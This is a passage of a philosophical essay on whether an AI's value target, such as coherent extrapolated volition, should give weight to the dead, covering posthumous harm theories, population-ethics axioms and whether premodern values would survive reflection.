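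Yudkowsky saw part of this problem when he asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. If Americans of 1800 had seen the America of 2000, abolitionists might have been glad that slavery had ended, but most would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. Some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. Others would have objected to federal law overriding the white voters of each state. With a veto, they could have prevented changes that almost nobody now regrets.

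If a better future would shock people today just as much, that is a reason not to rely on a Last Judge, a living person with an off switch whose reactions have not been extrapolated. In this respect, the judge would be more like the dead hand that Jefferson attacked than an extrapolated farmer would be, because the farmer's model would at least have had a chance to learn why the future turned out as it did.

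Anyone who wants to exclude the dead because the earth belongs to the living should therefore want the target to expire too. Jefferson's method would give a longer term today because people live longer. The typical adult in the world is about 40 and can expect to live into their late seventies, so half of today's adults will be dead in about 35 to 40 years. The AI could then set a new target by extrapolating the values of the people alive at that time.

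Madison's practical objections would apply to this too. People who expected to do badly from the next base would have a reason to fight as the date approached, and nobody could rely on a promise that ran past it. The AI would also have spent 40 years shaping the people it was about to consult, which is a new problem. But these are problems with a particular schedule, and anyone who thinks they outweigh its benefits has accepted that the living may sometimes bind people who come later. That makes it harder to deny the dead any authority on principle.

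By 2300, a target that the living fixed in 2030 would be as old as a law from the 1750s is now. Yudkowsky doesn't propose an expiry date, but he describes CEV as a way to give humanity breathing space rather than a permanent arrangement, and he says that today's people should make some of the key decisions in a way that is "not beyond the rethinking of future generations". This doesn't fit well with his guess that the first procedure might adopt a bill of rights forever. Holmes's argument could justify some of those rights, such as a right to take part in later decisions, because they would leave later people better able to govern themselves, but it couldn't justify making the rest of the target permanent.

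## Whether events after death can be good or bad for the dead

If events after a person's death can be good or bad for that person, the dead have posthumous interests that an AI could serve or set back. Without such interests, they have no stake in what an AI does and lose most of their claim under the all-affected principle.

Philosophers usually discuss this question on the assumption that there is no afterlife. If the dead still exist and can be happy or miserable, events on earth might affect them in the ordinary way, and there is no special puzzle. Heathwood also assumes that people stop existing when they die, so a corpse isn't a person in a very bad condition. He separates the question from whether *death* is bad for the person who dies. You could think that dying at 30 is terrible for a woman because of the years she loses, and still think that nothing that happens after she dies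 can be bad for her.

### What each theory of well-being implies

A theory of well-being is an account of what makes a life go well or badly for the person who lives it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) sorted these theories into three kinds, and most philosophers still use his list.

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. The dead feel neither, so a hedonist has to deny that they have posthumous interests.

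Desire theorists hold that it is good for people when what they want happens and bad for them when it doesn't, whether or not anyone finds out. In Heathwood's example, Zed wants his family to cremate his body, but they bury it instead. If all desires count, the burial is bad for Zed.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Different lists have different implications for the dead. If the list counts false belief as bad, an actor who dies this year convinced that a certain director will win an Oscar next year has a slightly worse life if the director loses. In a more serious example, the philosopher Barbara Baum Levenbook argues that sexually abusing a woman in a coma degrades her, which is bad for her even if she feels nothing, and that the same is true of abusing a corpse.

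People choose between theories of well-being partly by looking at what they imply about the dead, so it is hard to settle on a theory first and then use it to decide whether posthumous harm is possible. Ben Bramble counts it in favour of hedonism that it rules out posthumous harm. Mark Overvold, a desire theorist, found posthumous harm so implausible that he changed his theory to exclude it, by counting only desires for events that can't happen unless the person exists at the time.

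CEV fits better with desire theories of well-being than with hedonism, though it isn't itself a theory of well-being. A strict hedonist would presumably build an AI to make people happy, and would care what they wanted only as evidence of what would make them happy. Someone who prefers CEV therefore can't easily dismiss the dead on the grounds that they feel nothing.

### The argument from unfelt harm

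The main argument for posthumous harm goes back to Aristotle. He remarked that people think good and evil can befall a dead man in much the same way as a living man who doesn't know about them, and he gave honours, dishonours and the fortunes of a man's children as examples. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg revived the argument in 1974. Heathwood puts it roughly like this:

1. An event can be bad for someone even if it makes no difference to their experience.
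2. If so, an event that happens after someone's death can be bad for them.
3. So an event that happens after someone's death can be bad for them.

The usual support for the first premise is Thomas Nagel's example of a man who is betrayed by his friends, laughed at behind his back, and despised by people who are polite to his face. He never finds out and never suffers for it, but most people think this is a misfortune for him. Robert Nozick's experience machine also supports the premise. The machine gives you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Many people think they would be better off really writing the novel, even if they couldn't tell the difference.

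Hedonists reject these verdicts, and they have a competing intuition. Shelly Kagan asks how something could benefit a person if it never changes them.

Jeff McMahan gives an example for the second premise, which Frugé discusses at length in *Value After Death*. A man is on holiday on a remote island when his life's work collapses at home on Friday. The news can't reach him until Monday, and a shark kills him on Sunday. McMahan finds it hard to believe that the man's misfortune would be any different if the collapse had happened shortly after his death. In both versions, his life's work comes to nothing and he never finds out.

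Intuitions about such cases aren't very stable, though. In *The vulnerability of the dead*, Scarre (2013) imagines that King Priam of Troy died while the Greek fleet was still at sea, content with his life and unaware that his city and children were about to perish. Priam still seems tragic. But Scarre also describes a painter, clearly modelled on van Gogh, who longs for critics to admire his work and dies poor and miserable, sure that he has failed. Decades later the critics decide he was a genius, but it sounds strained to say that this made his life go better.

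Scarre thinks both reactions can be right. Priam cared about what he had built, and it fell. The painter's life was so wretched that his misery dominates our view of it, but if he had painted confidently for posterity, later fame would have been good for him. This seems plausible, but the painter's case still suggests that the benefit would be small, since even someone who thinks his fame did him some good would hardly think it made up for one year in the garret.

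### Who suffers the harm, and when

There is an obvious difference between the betrayed man and the dead one, which is that the betrayed man exists. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it hasn't come, and once it has come we don't exist. The same reasoning seems to apply to everything that happens later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) gives a careful version, which in outline is this:

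1. An event can affect people only by having a causal effect on them.
2. Nothing can have a causal effect on people while they don't exist.
3. People don't exist after they die.
4. No event can have a causal effect on people before it happens.
5. So no event after people's deaths can affect them at any time.

The argument doesn't require victims to exist when the harmful act occurs. If a company dumps toxic waste near the house where Jules will be born two years later, it may well harm him. But that harm would occur once he is alive, and the dead will never be alive again.

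Most defenders of posthumous harm reply that the harm occurs before death. George Pitcher and Feinberg both took this view in 1984. When Zed's family bury him, they make it true that the living Zed had a wish that was never going to come true, and having such a wish was bad for him at the time. This needs no backward causation. Heathwood compares it to the case of Mia, who announces that she is smoking her last cigarette. If she smokes again in five years, that makes it true that today's cigarette wasn't her last, but it doesn't cause any change in today's cigarette.

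James Stacey Taylor accepts that this sort of dependence on the future is usually unproblematic, but says the defenders still have to show that *harm* can work that way. Heathwood thinks they can, because anyone who believes that having a frustrated desire is bad for a person need only apply that belief to Zed. Joan Callahan worries that if Zed's harm dates from his lifetime, a careless undertaker would be to blame before doing anything wrong. Raymond Belliotti answers that the undertaker need not be to blame until the act, even if the harm occurs earlier.

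Frugé prefers to say that the harm occurs after death. In his variation on the island case, Aggie, an agricultural entrepreneur, loses one project after another from Friday to Monday, but the shark kills her on Sunday. If Friday's losses are bad for her on Friday, he thinks it is arbitrary to deny that Monday's are bad for her on Monday. He concludes that for an event to be bad for someone at a given time, they must have been alive earlier but needn't be alive then. The example gives a good reason to count Monday's losses if Friday's count. It is less convincing about when the harm occurs, since Pitcher could say that the losses on all four days made Aggie's earlier efforts futile.

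Another possibility is that the harm has no date. If people ridicule a dead woman on a Tuesday, this may be bad for her without being bad for her on any particular day. The view fails as a general account of harm, because a headache is bad for you while you have it. Limiting it to the dead looks like an ad hoc way to avoid the problem.

Some philosophers have instead looked for something that outlives the person and can suffer the harm in their place. Feinberg at first proposed people's interests, then withdrew the idea because it treats each interest as a little person. Daniel Sperling proposes a non-material "Human Subject" that always exists. Frugé once suggested that people continue to exist as abstract objects. It is hard to see how an abstract object could be badly off, or why that would be bad for Zed. Belliotti points to a person's life story, which later events can spoil, but concludes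 that spoiling the story doesn't harm the person.

The reply that the harm occurs before death seems the best of these. One difficulty is that people don't normally think they have got what they wanted until it happens. But it means the victim certainly existed at the time of the harm. If this view is right, what an AI does in the 2030s could affect how well someone's life went in the 1290s.

### Wrongs without harm

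The sceptics have a different explanation of why people should respect Zed's wishes. Ernest Partridge denied in 1981 that anyone can harm the dead, but he accepted that people can wrong them. Zed's family may have wronged him by breaking a promise to him, violating a right he had, or doing something to his property without his consent, even if his life went no worse as a result.

Partridge also reverses the argument from unfelt harm. He is surer that the dead are beyond harm than that the betrayed man is worse off, so he concludes that nothing can be bad for people unless it affects their experience. Callahan, too, argues both that there is no one left to be harmed and that harm requires experience. Taylor argues for hedonism directly, and says that thwarting people's interests after they die doesn't affect their lives. Walter Glannon, another sceptic, thinks harm has to be a real change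 for the worse in someone's body or mind. Christopher Belshaw imagines an author who dies before publication, and whose experience is the same whether the book flops or sells well. Scarre fairly objects that nobody disputes this, and that the example settles the matter only for people who already think experience is all that counts.

A commenter on *What we owe the past* offers a more practical explanation, which is that societies probably run more smoothly if people can expect others to make some effort to carry out their wishes after they die. This is a reason to honour recent wills, but it gives little reason to count someone who died in 1300, because few living people will feel less secure about their own wills if an AI ignores that person.

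If the dead can be wronged without being harmed, some of them would have limited protection. A promise has to have been made, and a right has to be to something in particular. Nobody promised a medieval farmer that his opinions would help shape the future. On Partridge's view, an AI should keep any outstanding promises, avoid slander and perhaps leave graves alone. It could do all this without including the dead in the extrapolation base.

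It may also be inconsistent to hold that the dead can be wronged but not harmed. Heathwood points out that someone who rejects posthumous harm because nobody is there to suffer it may have to reject posthumous wrongs for the same reason. Luper (2018), in *The moral standing of the dead*, argues instead that some events after death are good or bad for the dead, which explains how we can owe them anything.

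There is little evidence of what ordinary people believe. Heathwood's impression is that most people deny posthumous harm. Levenbook observes that people resist the idea of posthumous wrongs less than the idea of posthumous harms, which would fit Partridge's view. Neither claim is based on a survey. A good survey would need careful wording because, as Scarre says, "Can the dead be harmed?" might mean whether something that doesn't exist can suffer harm, or whether later events can be bad for the person who once lived. The forum post *Whether to care about the desires of the dead* makes a similar point about fulfilling a desire. One consistent concept of fulfilment requires the person to be alive at the time and another doesn't, and its author doubts that either is the "true" one.

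### Which wishes outlast the person

Even if some version of the desire theory is right, it doesn't follow that everything a dead person wanted counts. Parfit notes that many desires are conditional on their own persistence. If he wants to swim when the moon rises, he probably wants this only if he still feels like swimming by then. Most everyday wishes are like this. A dead farmer who wanted a warmer bed and a kinder lord no longer has a stake in either. Wishes about what happens after one's death are the clearest exceptions, because anyone who expects to stop existing knows the wish will be gone by then.

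But some past desires don't seem to matter, and every desire of the dead is past. Richard Brandt imagines that his son, at six, decides to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If the son no longer wants to at 50, it seems silly to say that staying on the ground is bad for him. A simple explanation is that desires count only while people have them, which would exclude all the desires of the dead.

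Defenders can say that the boy's wish was conditional on his still having it, while Zed's wasn't. But the boy might have insisted at six that he wanted the ride even if he no longer wanted it at 50, and his wish would still seem not to matter. A better answer is that the boy changed his mind and the dead haven't. In the version of this answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people cancel a desire when they give it up voluntarily, which includes drifting away from it in ways they don't oppose. Heathwood objects that it would be strange to put the boy on the roller coaster at 50 even if he had lost his wish through a blow to the head.

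When Parfit was young, he most wanted to be a poet. He stopped wanting this without deciding that poetry mattered less, and he finds it hard to believe that his old desire gives him a strong reason to write poems now.

Bykvist (2003), in *The Moral Relevance of Past Preferences*, and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, discuss how this problem affects the moral relevance of preferences. Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines that Tom is deciding whether to sell the house he inherited from his parents. His sister used to be strongly against selling but is now mildly in favour. If past preferences count by strength alone, Tom should keep the house for her sake, even though she no longer objects. Rønnow-Rasmussen then compares a world of living beings who enjoy their lives with an empty world that contains everything the dead ever wanted. On the same view, the empty world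 is better if the dead wanted those things strongly enough.

He finds this absurd but can't find a principled way to count past preferences for less. If satisfying a preference is good in itself, it should be equally good whether or not it competes with a living person's preference. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give the dead a limited share just by discounting their desires, though it is less serious if the discount has another source. The people who choose a value target are choosing a decision rule, and they might weight the living more heavily because the living have to put up with the results.

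Parfit's Success Theory would shrink the problem by counting only people's desires about their own lives. In one of his examples, he meets a stranger on a train who tells him her ambitions, and he comes to want very much that she succeeds. They never meet again. If she succeeds, this doesn't seem to make his life go better. Nor does the survival of Venice, if he only wishes for it. But suppose he works for 50 years to save Venice and a flood destroys it after his death. Then his life's work was in vain, and Parfit thinks it is defensible to say that his life went less well than people had believed, though it is also defensible to deny this.

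On this view, people keep an interest after death in what happens to their bodies, their reputations and the projects they devoted their lives to, but they have no interest in how everyone else should live unless they made that their project.

### A farmer's three wishes

A farmer who died in 1300 might have wanted priests to say masses for his soul, his fields to stay in the family, and the Church to go on suppressing heresy. All three wishes could be fulfilled after his death.

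The masses are about him, so they count on Parfit's restricted view. But he wanted them because he believed they would shorten his time in purgatory. If purgatory exists, he still exists and has an ordinary interest in the masses, which doesn't depend on the arguments above. If it doesn't exist, the masses can't help him, and the first clause of Yudkowsky's formula would remove the wish along with the false belief. He may also have wanted the village to remember his name. If anyone still knew the name, an AI could satisfy that wish with an inscription, without affecting how other people live.

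The wish about the fields looks stronger. If he spent 30 years clearing them and his sons sold them a week after the funeral, his work failed in a way that mattered to him. The difficulty is that history has almost certainly settled the matter. Suppose the family lost the land in 1349, when plague reached the village. Then his wish failed in 1349, and nothing an AI does can change that. It could hand the fields to his descendants, but after nearly 30 generations he probably has either none or a great many, and this wouldn't be the same as keeping the land in the family. He may not have cared about such distant relatives anyway. Scarre doubts that it would have been as bad for Priam if Troy had fallen a century after his death, because people usually care less about their remote descendants. (He allows for exceptions, such as a poet who would rather be remembered in 2,000 years than in 200.)

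The farmer's wish about heresy is mostly about other people. If all desires count, every Protestant and atheist alive today makes his life go slightly worse. The Success Theory avoids this because the farmer didn't devote his life to suppressing heresy, just as Parfit didn't devote his to the stranger's career. The theory does less well with an inquisitor who hunted heretics for 40 years. Their survival makes his life's work a failure, just as the flood in Venice does Parfit's, so the theory gives his wish more weight than the farmer's.

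One solution is to count only desires for things worth wanting, as David Papineau suggests. But then the AI needs a view of what is worth wanting before it starts, and CEV was meant to avoid writing one in. It seems better to accept that the inquisitor had an interest and deny that it gives him a claim on anyone else. In Scarre's example, Brown raises his children to defend his religion, and they abandon it as soon as he is dead. His project has failed, and perhaps his life went worse because of it, but his children had no duty to go on believing for his sake.

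### Euclid and the Egyptologists

Economists who compare policies often treat the welfare of the dead as fixed. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, built a theory on an axiom they call *independence of the utilities of the dead*, where a person's utility is a number for how well their whole life went. According to this axiom, when two options leave the dead equally well off, it shouldn't matter how well off they were. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Intertemporal Social Evaluation*, give a formal version. Leaving out dates of birth and lengths of life, which must also be the same for the dead under both options, it is:

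$$(u, \bar{u}) \succeq (v, \bar{u}) \iff (u, \bar{v}) \succeq (v, \bar{v})$$

Here $u$ and $v$ list the utilities that people not yet born would have under the two options, $\bar{u}$ lists the utilities of people whose lives are over, and $\bar{v}$ is any other list for the same dead people. The symbol $\succeq$ means "at least as good as". So if the first option is at least as good as the second when the dead had very bad lives, it must also be at least as good when they had very good ones.

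Combined with three others, this seemingly modest condition leaves only rules that apply some increasing function $g$ to each person's utility and add up the results, $\sum g(u_i)$. The other conditions are that it doesn't matter who is who, that small changes in utility don't cause jumps in the ranking, and that an option is better if someone gains and nobody loses, whenever they live. Under any of these rules, a person's utility doesn't affect the comparison between options that leave that person equally well off.

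People find this attractive because of a related objection about Egyptology. The objection is to the *average view*, on which a population is better if its average utility is higher. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2001) illustrates the problem with a single parent whose disabled child will have a utility of zero without extra help. The parent can either spend money on helping that child or have a second child and spend the money on it. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead.

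| Option | Parent | First child | Second child | Average if Euclid's utility is 4 | Average if Euclid's utility is −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the first child | 6 | 5 | none | 5 | 1/3 |
| Have a second child | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 1/2 |

On the average view, the parent should help the first child if Euclid had a good life and have another if he had a dreadful one. Deciding whether to have a child would therefore require research into how happy the ancient Egyptians were. In *Sum of Averages*, Grill tries to save the average view by averaging the wellbeing of lives that start at the same time, then adding up the averages. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies against the Sum of Averages* replies to Grill and rejects this version too.

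The axiom applies only when the dead are equally well off under both options, and anyone who believes in posthumous interests denies that they always are. It would therefore be a mistake to use it as an argument against counting the dead in a value target. Suppose that having the second child would destroy the last copy of a book that Euclid wanted people to keep, and that this lowers his utility from 4 to 2. Helping the first child then gives a total utility of 15, and having the second gives 14. If the book were not at stake, having the second child would give 16. Euclid's loss changes which option has the higher total, but this doesn't violate the axiom, which doesn't apply when his utility differs between the options.

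Posthumous interests make Egyptology relevant again, but in a different way. The parent would need to know what Euclid wanted, and Euclid's happiness would matter only as it bore on that. This isn't absurd for some wishes. A museum deciding whether to display a mummy could reasonably ask whether the man had wanted his tomb to stay shut. It would be much stranger if the marriage laws of 2300 depended on a newly discovered papyrus about what Egyptians thought of divorce. The objection is therefore strongest against wishes about how everyone should live, which the Success Theory mostly excludes for other reasons.

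### How much a surviving interest could claim

The most plausible view seems to be that an event after someone's death can be bad for them if it ruins what they gave their life to, or if it concerns their body or good name. Hedonists will reject even this. People who count every desire will say that other events can also be good or bad for the dead, but they have to explain why the stranger's success is good for Parfit and why the empty world isn't better than ours.

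Even a real harm might not give an AI much reason to act. If the harm to the farmer falls in his lifetime, it is over, and people often care less about past suffering. In another of Parfit's examples, which Heathwood applies to the dead, a patient wakes up in hospital unable to remember whether he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it tomorrow. He hopes it was the ten hours. If it is rational to prefer a much larger harm because it is past, perhaps everyone can ignore harms to the dead. But the patient is thinking about his own pain. It is less clear that others, including an AI deciding about the farmer, should share his preference, or that it makes sense for harms that nobody feels.

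A bigger limit is that we can no longer affect many of these interests. Farmers have ploughed up the graves, the families have lost the fields, and the people who might have remembered the names are dead too. The interests we can still affect mostly concern known graves, reputations and long projects that are still going.

Those projects matter more than one would expect from their number. People have died to keep languages and religions alive, and some of these still exist. If one of the languages disappears in 2100, everyone who fought for it over several centuries will have failed. On the Success Theory, that failure is bad for all of them, and an AI could prevent it. Their claim has the same limit as Brown's, though. It gives the AI a reason to record the language and teach it to anyone who wants to learn, but it doesn't justify making a child speak it.

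Claims like these are about particular things, so an AI could respect them through a few standing rules, such as one against disturbing known graves without a good reason. Heathwood ends his chapter unsure whether posthumous harm is real. Someone who shares his doubt can still accept the less burdensome rules. Leaving a grave alone is usually so little trouble for the living that even a modest chance of its mattering to the dead person is reason enough to do it. The same chance would be a poor reason to let the dead help decide whom people may marry in 2300.

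## Whether premodern people would keep premodern values after reflection

If coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) counted a farmer from 1300, it would use his extrapolated opinions, not the ones he died with. The idea of him helping to decide whom people may marry in 2300 is alarming mainly because of what he thought about marriage, and extrapolation might change that. He might end up with ordinary modern opinions, opinions nobody holds today, or his old opinions and better arguments for them.

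Whether premodern people would keep a value after reflection depends on why they held it. Some practices, such as killing children to bring rain, rested on factual mistakes. Slavery and rank had the support of people who benefited from them. But many people valued honour and piety for their own sake.

### Children killed for rain

Archaeologists digging at the Great Temple in Mexico City found the remains of 42 children whom Aztec priests had killed for the rain god Tlaloc, probably during a drought in the 1450s. Suppose the AI extrapolates one of those priests. Under "knew more", he learns how rain forms and that killing children doesn't cause it. He still wants the maize to grow so that people don't starve, but he now knows that sacrifice doesn't help. He is like Fred, who asked for box A only because he thought the diamond was in it. Under "thought faster", he works out what does help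 in a drought, such as storing grain. The other two clauses would then change little.

A real priest might refuse to consider that Tlaloc doesn't exist, since he would then have killed children for nothing. Yudkowsky discusses a version of Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond is in box B but would still be indignant to find box A empty. He calls Fred's volition on this point muddled, and muddled wishes add less to the agreement that the AI acts on. The priest may also have believed that people owed the gods blood because the gods had sacrificed themselves to set the sun moving. This is also a factual belief, though not one about rain, and people would owe no such debt if the gods didn't exist.

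### A landowner and his slaves

A Roman landowner of 150 CE might believe that some people are slaves by nature, as Aristotle had argued. The first clause would remove that belief but might not change what he wants. Roman courts kept enforcing slavery even though the Roman jurist Florentinus defined it as ownership of one person by another "contrary to nature".

Thinking faster might remove the landowner's practical need for slaves, because an AI could run the estate without them. But owning people also gave him rank, which a machine can't replace. The same problem could arise with the living. Arbital considers the possibility that most living people, even after extrapolation, would want it to be legal to own artificial minds as slaves, provided they were among the owners.

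The effect of the third clause depends on the landowner's ideals. The philosopher Seneca urged a friend to dine with his slaves and treat them as fellow human beings, but didn't tell him to free them. A landowner who wished he were more like Seneca might only become a gentler master.

The clause "had grown up farther together" seems more likely to change a slaveholder's mind, because his slaves would be among the people he grew up with. In the AI's model, they could argue with him safely, which they couldn't do in life, and he would understand their lives as well as they did. If he still didn't care, no clause would make him care, and his wish would have to compete with the slaves' wishes.

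### A glorious death

Arbital's ancient Greeks, who would have programmed a superintelligence to give people glorious deaths in battle, are a harder case. Arbital also imagines them building a CEV, looking at the future it would produce, and being horrified that it contains no glorious deaths. This assumes that extrapolation would remove their desire for such deaths, which isn't obvious.

More knowledge could make a Greek warrior value fame either more or less. In the *Iliad*, Achilles chooses a short life with lasting fame over a long and obscure one. In the *Odyssey*, his ghost says he would rather be a poor man's hired hand than king of all the dead. So Greek poets had already imagined Achilles having doubts after learning that the underworld is dismal. But a warrior who learned that there was no underworld might want fame even more, because nothing else of him could last.

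After longer reflection, premodern people might still value honour but no longer kill for it. In one of Arbital's examples, someone wants revenge on the Capulet family but would give up the idea after a long talk about how revenge affects civilisations. Something similar has happened in real societies. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that duelling and foot-binding ended partly because people who still cared about honour came to see these practices as dishonourable.

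The third clause could strengthen the warrior's attachment to honour, since he presumably wished he were braver. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, uses the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, so his dislike is a taste. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even if he someday wants to be. The warrior's attachment to honour is probably an ideal too. If the AI predicts that after enough changes he would be content to die old in bed, he may see this as a reason to refuse the changes.

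Yudkowsky's formula gives him some room to refuse. It asks for volitions "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which means leaving out desires and traits that people would not want their volition to reflect. The warrior could ask the AI to ignore his fear of death, and a pious man could ask it to ignore his occasional resentment of God. But he couldn't use this phrase to keep a false belief, because it covers desires and traits rather than facts.

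Piety may also be hard for a better-informed self to judge fairly. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, a 1994 paper by Sobel that *Against Utilitarianism* discusses in connection with CEV, argues that nobody can know firsthand what every possible life is like, because some experiences depend on not having had others. Growing up Amish without knowing what the outside world offers is one example. A medieval nun's faith may be another. After learning modern astronomy and comparing 50 religions, she could remember that faith, but perhaps couldn't feel what it was like to have no alternative. If so, her extrapolated self might give up piety partly because she could no longer appreciate it.

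### Whether everyone would end up in the same place

In the January 2013 discussion of whom CEV should count, one participant predicted that modern Westerners would hate the extrapolated volition of Europeans alive in 1300. Another replied that a good extrapolation would prevent this. They argued that it should make little difference whether the process started with ancient Greeks or with people today, because the process would supply most of the content. The first participant doubted that extrapolating even modern humanity would produce anything, and argued that the same process surely wouldn't bring an AI that wanted only paperclips to human values.

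A third participant suggested that the Greeks might end up with modern values if the AI modelled social and technological change, since such change turned the values of ancient Greece into today's. The participant added that this assumes history could have gone only one way, which they found highly implausible.

Yudkowsky has a different reason to expect agreement. He argues that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hate each other, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes agree. This would cancel much of medieval malice. An Englishman's wish to see France ruined would cancel a Frenchman's wish to see England ruined, and both might want their children to live. The argument helps much less with values that most premodern societies shared, such as men's authority over women. Half the dead were women, and many of them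 might reject that authority after reflection, but support for it wouldn't cancel out the way mutual hatreds do.

Yudkowsky doesn't promise that everyone would agree. He thinks it quite unlikely that there is one grand moral theory everyone would discover, and he accepts that people might turn out not to want anything coherent. He also notes that people who expect agreement tend to expect others to adopt their views. In his example, careful al-Qaeda programmers want the AI to extrapolate everyone far enough that they accept Islam. A bishop in 1300 would have had similar hopes for Christianity, and readers today may be making the same mistake when they imagine the farmer coming to share roughly their own opinions.

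If people did converge, their shared values might not be especially modern. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and that by 2025 it killed more than 70 billion land animals. If reflection condemns factory farming, most people alive today would have to give up a habit that medieval farmers never had.

### What philosophers have made of convergence

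The philosopher Michael Smith argued in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem* that fully rational people, with no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones and a coherent set of desires, would converge on the same desires. He allowed for differences in taste, since people who disagree about beer and wine can still agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to order it. His main evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement.

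Sobel objects that moral arguments have often succeeded for reasons other than facts and logic. They contained errors of fact or logic, were aimed at listeners in no position to object, relied on a shared upbringing, or persuaded people for reasons unrelated to their quality. Agreement produced in these ways is no evidence of what rational people would conclude. He says Smith needs a series of cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic.

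Smith has since given up the argument. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who study each other's views carefully. Shinger remains a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they do, and Shcanlon remains a contractualist, who judges them by principles people could justify to one another. To say which of them reasoned badly, you would already need to know which moral view is right, which is what Smith had hoped to establish through convergence. He now tries to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent.

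Sobel's criticism damages CEV less than it damages Smith's view, because Smith needed agreement among all *possible* rational beings, whatever their starting desires, while CEV needs agreement only among humans, who have broadly similar brains and emotions. It leaves open whether humans would agree, though it removes the most obvious evidence that they would. The forum post *So You Want to Save the World* also calls convergence far from clear, citing Sobel and a 2009 paper by Döring and Steinhoff.

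Partial agreement may be easier to defend. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that enlightened people who fully understood one another would come to share values. Lillehammer replies in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* that the argument supports this only for a limited range of fairly basic values. If those include avoiding pain and caring for children, the farmer and a modern reader would have a good deal in common but might still disagree about blasphemy.

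In the Forethought essay, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that people will converge even with help from superintelligent advisers. They compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but if they walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. People today have done very little moral reflection, so they may agree now only because they haven't gone far yet.

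MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that if there are objective moral truths, the correct view would probably strike most people as alien, and they might not act on it even if they came to believe it. If there are none, they argue, people who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have no particular reason to reach the same answers. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that if some moral truths are universal, even an AI capable of open reflection could converge with humans on some judgements. Neither work establishes whether such truths exist.

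Forethought sets a very high standard for agreement. In its example, two people both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, but still disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. This disagreement could greatly affect how a civilisation uses a galaxy, but it isn't what worries people who fear the farmer's vote.

The comparison with a walk also gives a reason to worry less about counting the dead. If reflection scatters people in all directions, the dead would scatter too and would not form a premodern bloc. Two medieval neighbours might end up as far from each other as from someone alive now. The dead could impose premodern values only if they stayed close together during the extrapolation and ended up somewhere different from the living. This could happen if their ideals resist change, as the warrior's might,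 or if they keep one another from changing.

### What the history of morality can show

Real societies have never done what CEV describes, so the evidence about moral agreement and change is indirect. The most systematic evidence of agreement is a 2019 study by the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and two colleagues, who searched written accounts of 60 societies for passages about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting property. People considered the behaviour good in 961 of the 962 cases where a passage showed how they judged it. The exception was Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a sign of dominance.

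This suggests that the living and the dead would start with much in common. But it concerns what people approved of *before* reflection, so it can't show what they would approve of afterwards. It also doesn't cover how people rank these behaviours when they conflict, and societies often rank them differently. Two of the seven, bravery and deference, are close to the values that people fear from the past, so the dead might agree on them for longer than modern readers would like.

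The share of Americans who told Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. Yudkowsky's Americans of 1800 would have been horrified, yet within two lifetimes most people had stopped objecting. But most adults of 1958 were dead by 2021, so the rise reflects both people changing their minds and younger people replacing those who died. In 2020, the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey looked at surveys that questioned the same Americans three times over four years. On most topics, people's answers varied around a settled view and showed little lasting change. A society can therefore change its values without many of its members reconsidering theirs. This weakens the hope that the farmer would come to share his descendants' values, although four years of ordinary life is a poor substitute for the reflection in CEV.

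Countries' values aren't clearly converging either. Forethought cites the World Values Survey for a general shift towards secular and self-expressive values as countries industrialise, and says that different moral views seem to be broadly converging on liberal democratic ones. But in a 2024 study of answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found that national values had moved further apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries pulled away from the rest. Neighbouring countries had become more alike. These findings undermine the idea that the world is already converging and that an AI would only have to speed up the process. They don't show that reflection makes people diverge, since many things besides reflection changed over those 40 years.

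It is unclear whether abolition is better evidence of reflection, even though people argued about slavery for so long, because historians disagree about why Britain acted. In 1944, Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies had become less profitable. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that British slavery was still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that the campaign against the trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for 60 years. But even if the motive was mostly moral, the movement may have depended on luck. Christopher Leslie Brown argued in 2006 that it grew out of the crisis of the American Revolution and might easily never have happened. Many other countries then abolished slavery under British pressure, so their decisions are weak evidence of what they would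 have concluded by themselves.

None of these accounts would settle what a slave owner would decide after reflection. Economic causes could have ended slavery even if slave owners would still have defended it after reflection. And if abolition depended on luck, reflection could still have led them to support it, just as a mathematician may find by accident a proof that anyone who studies it would accept.

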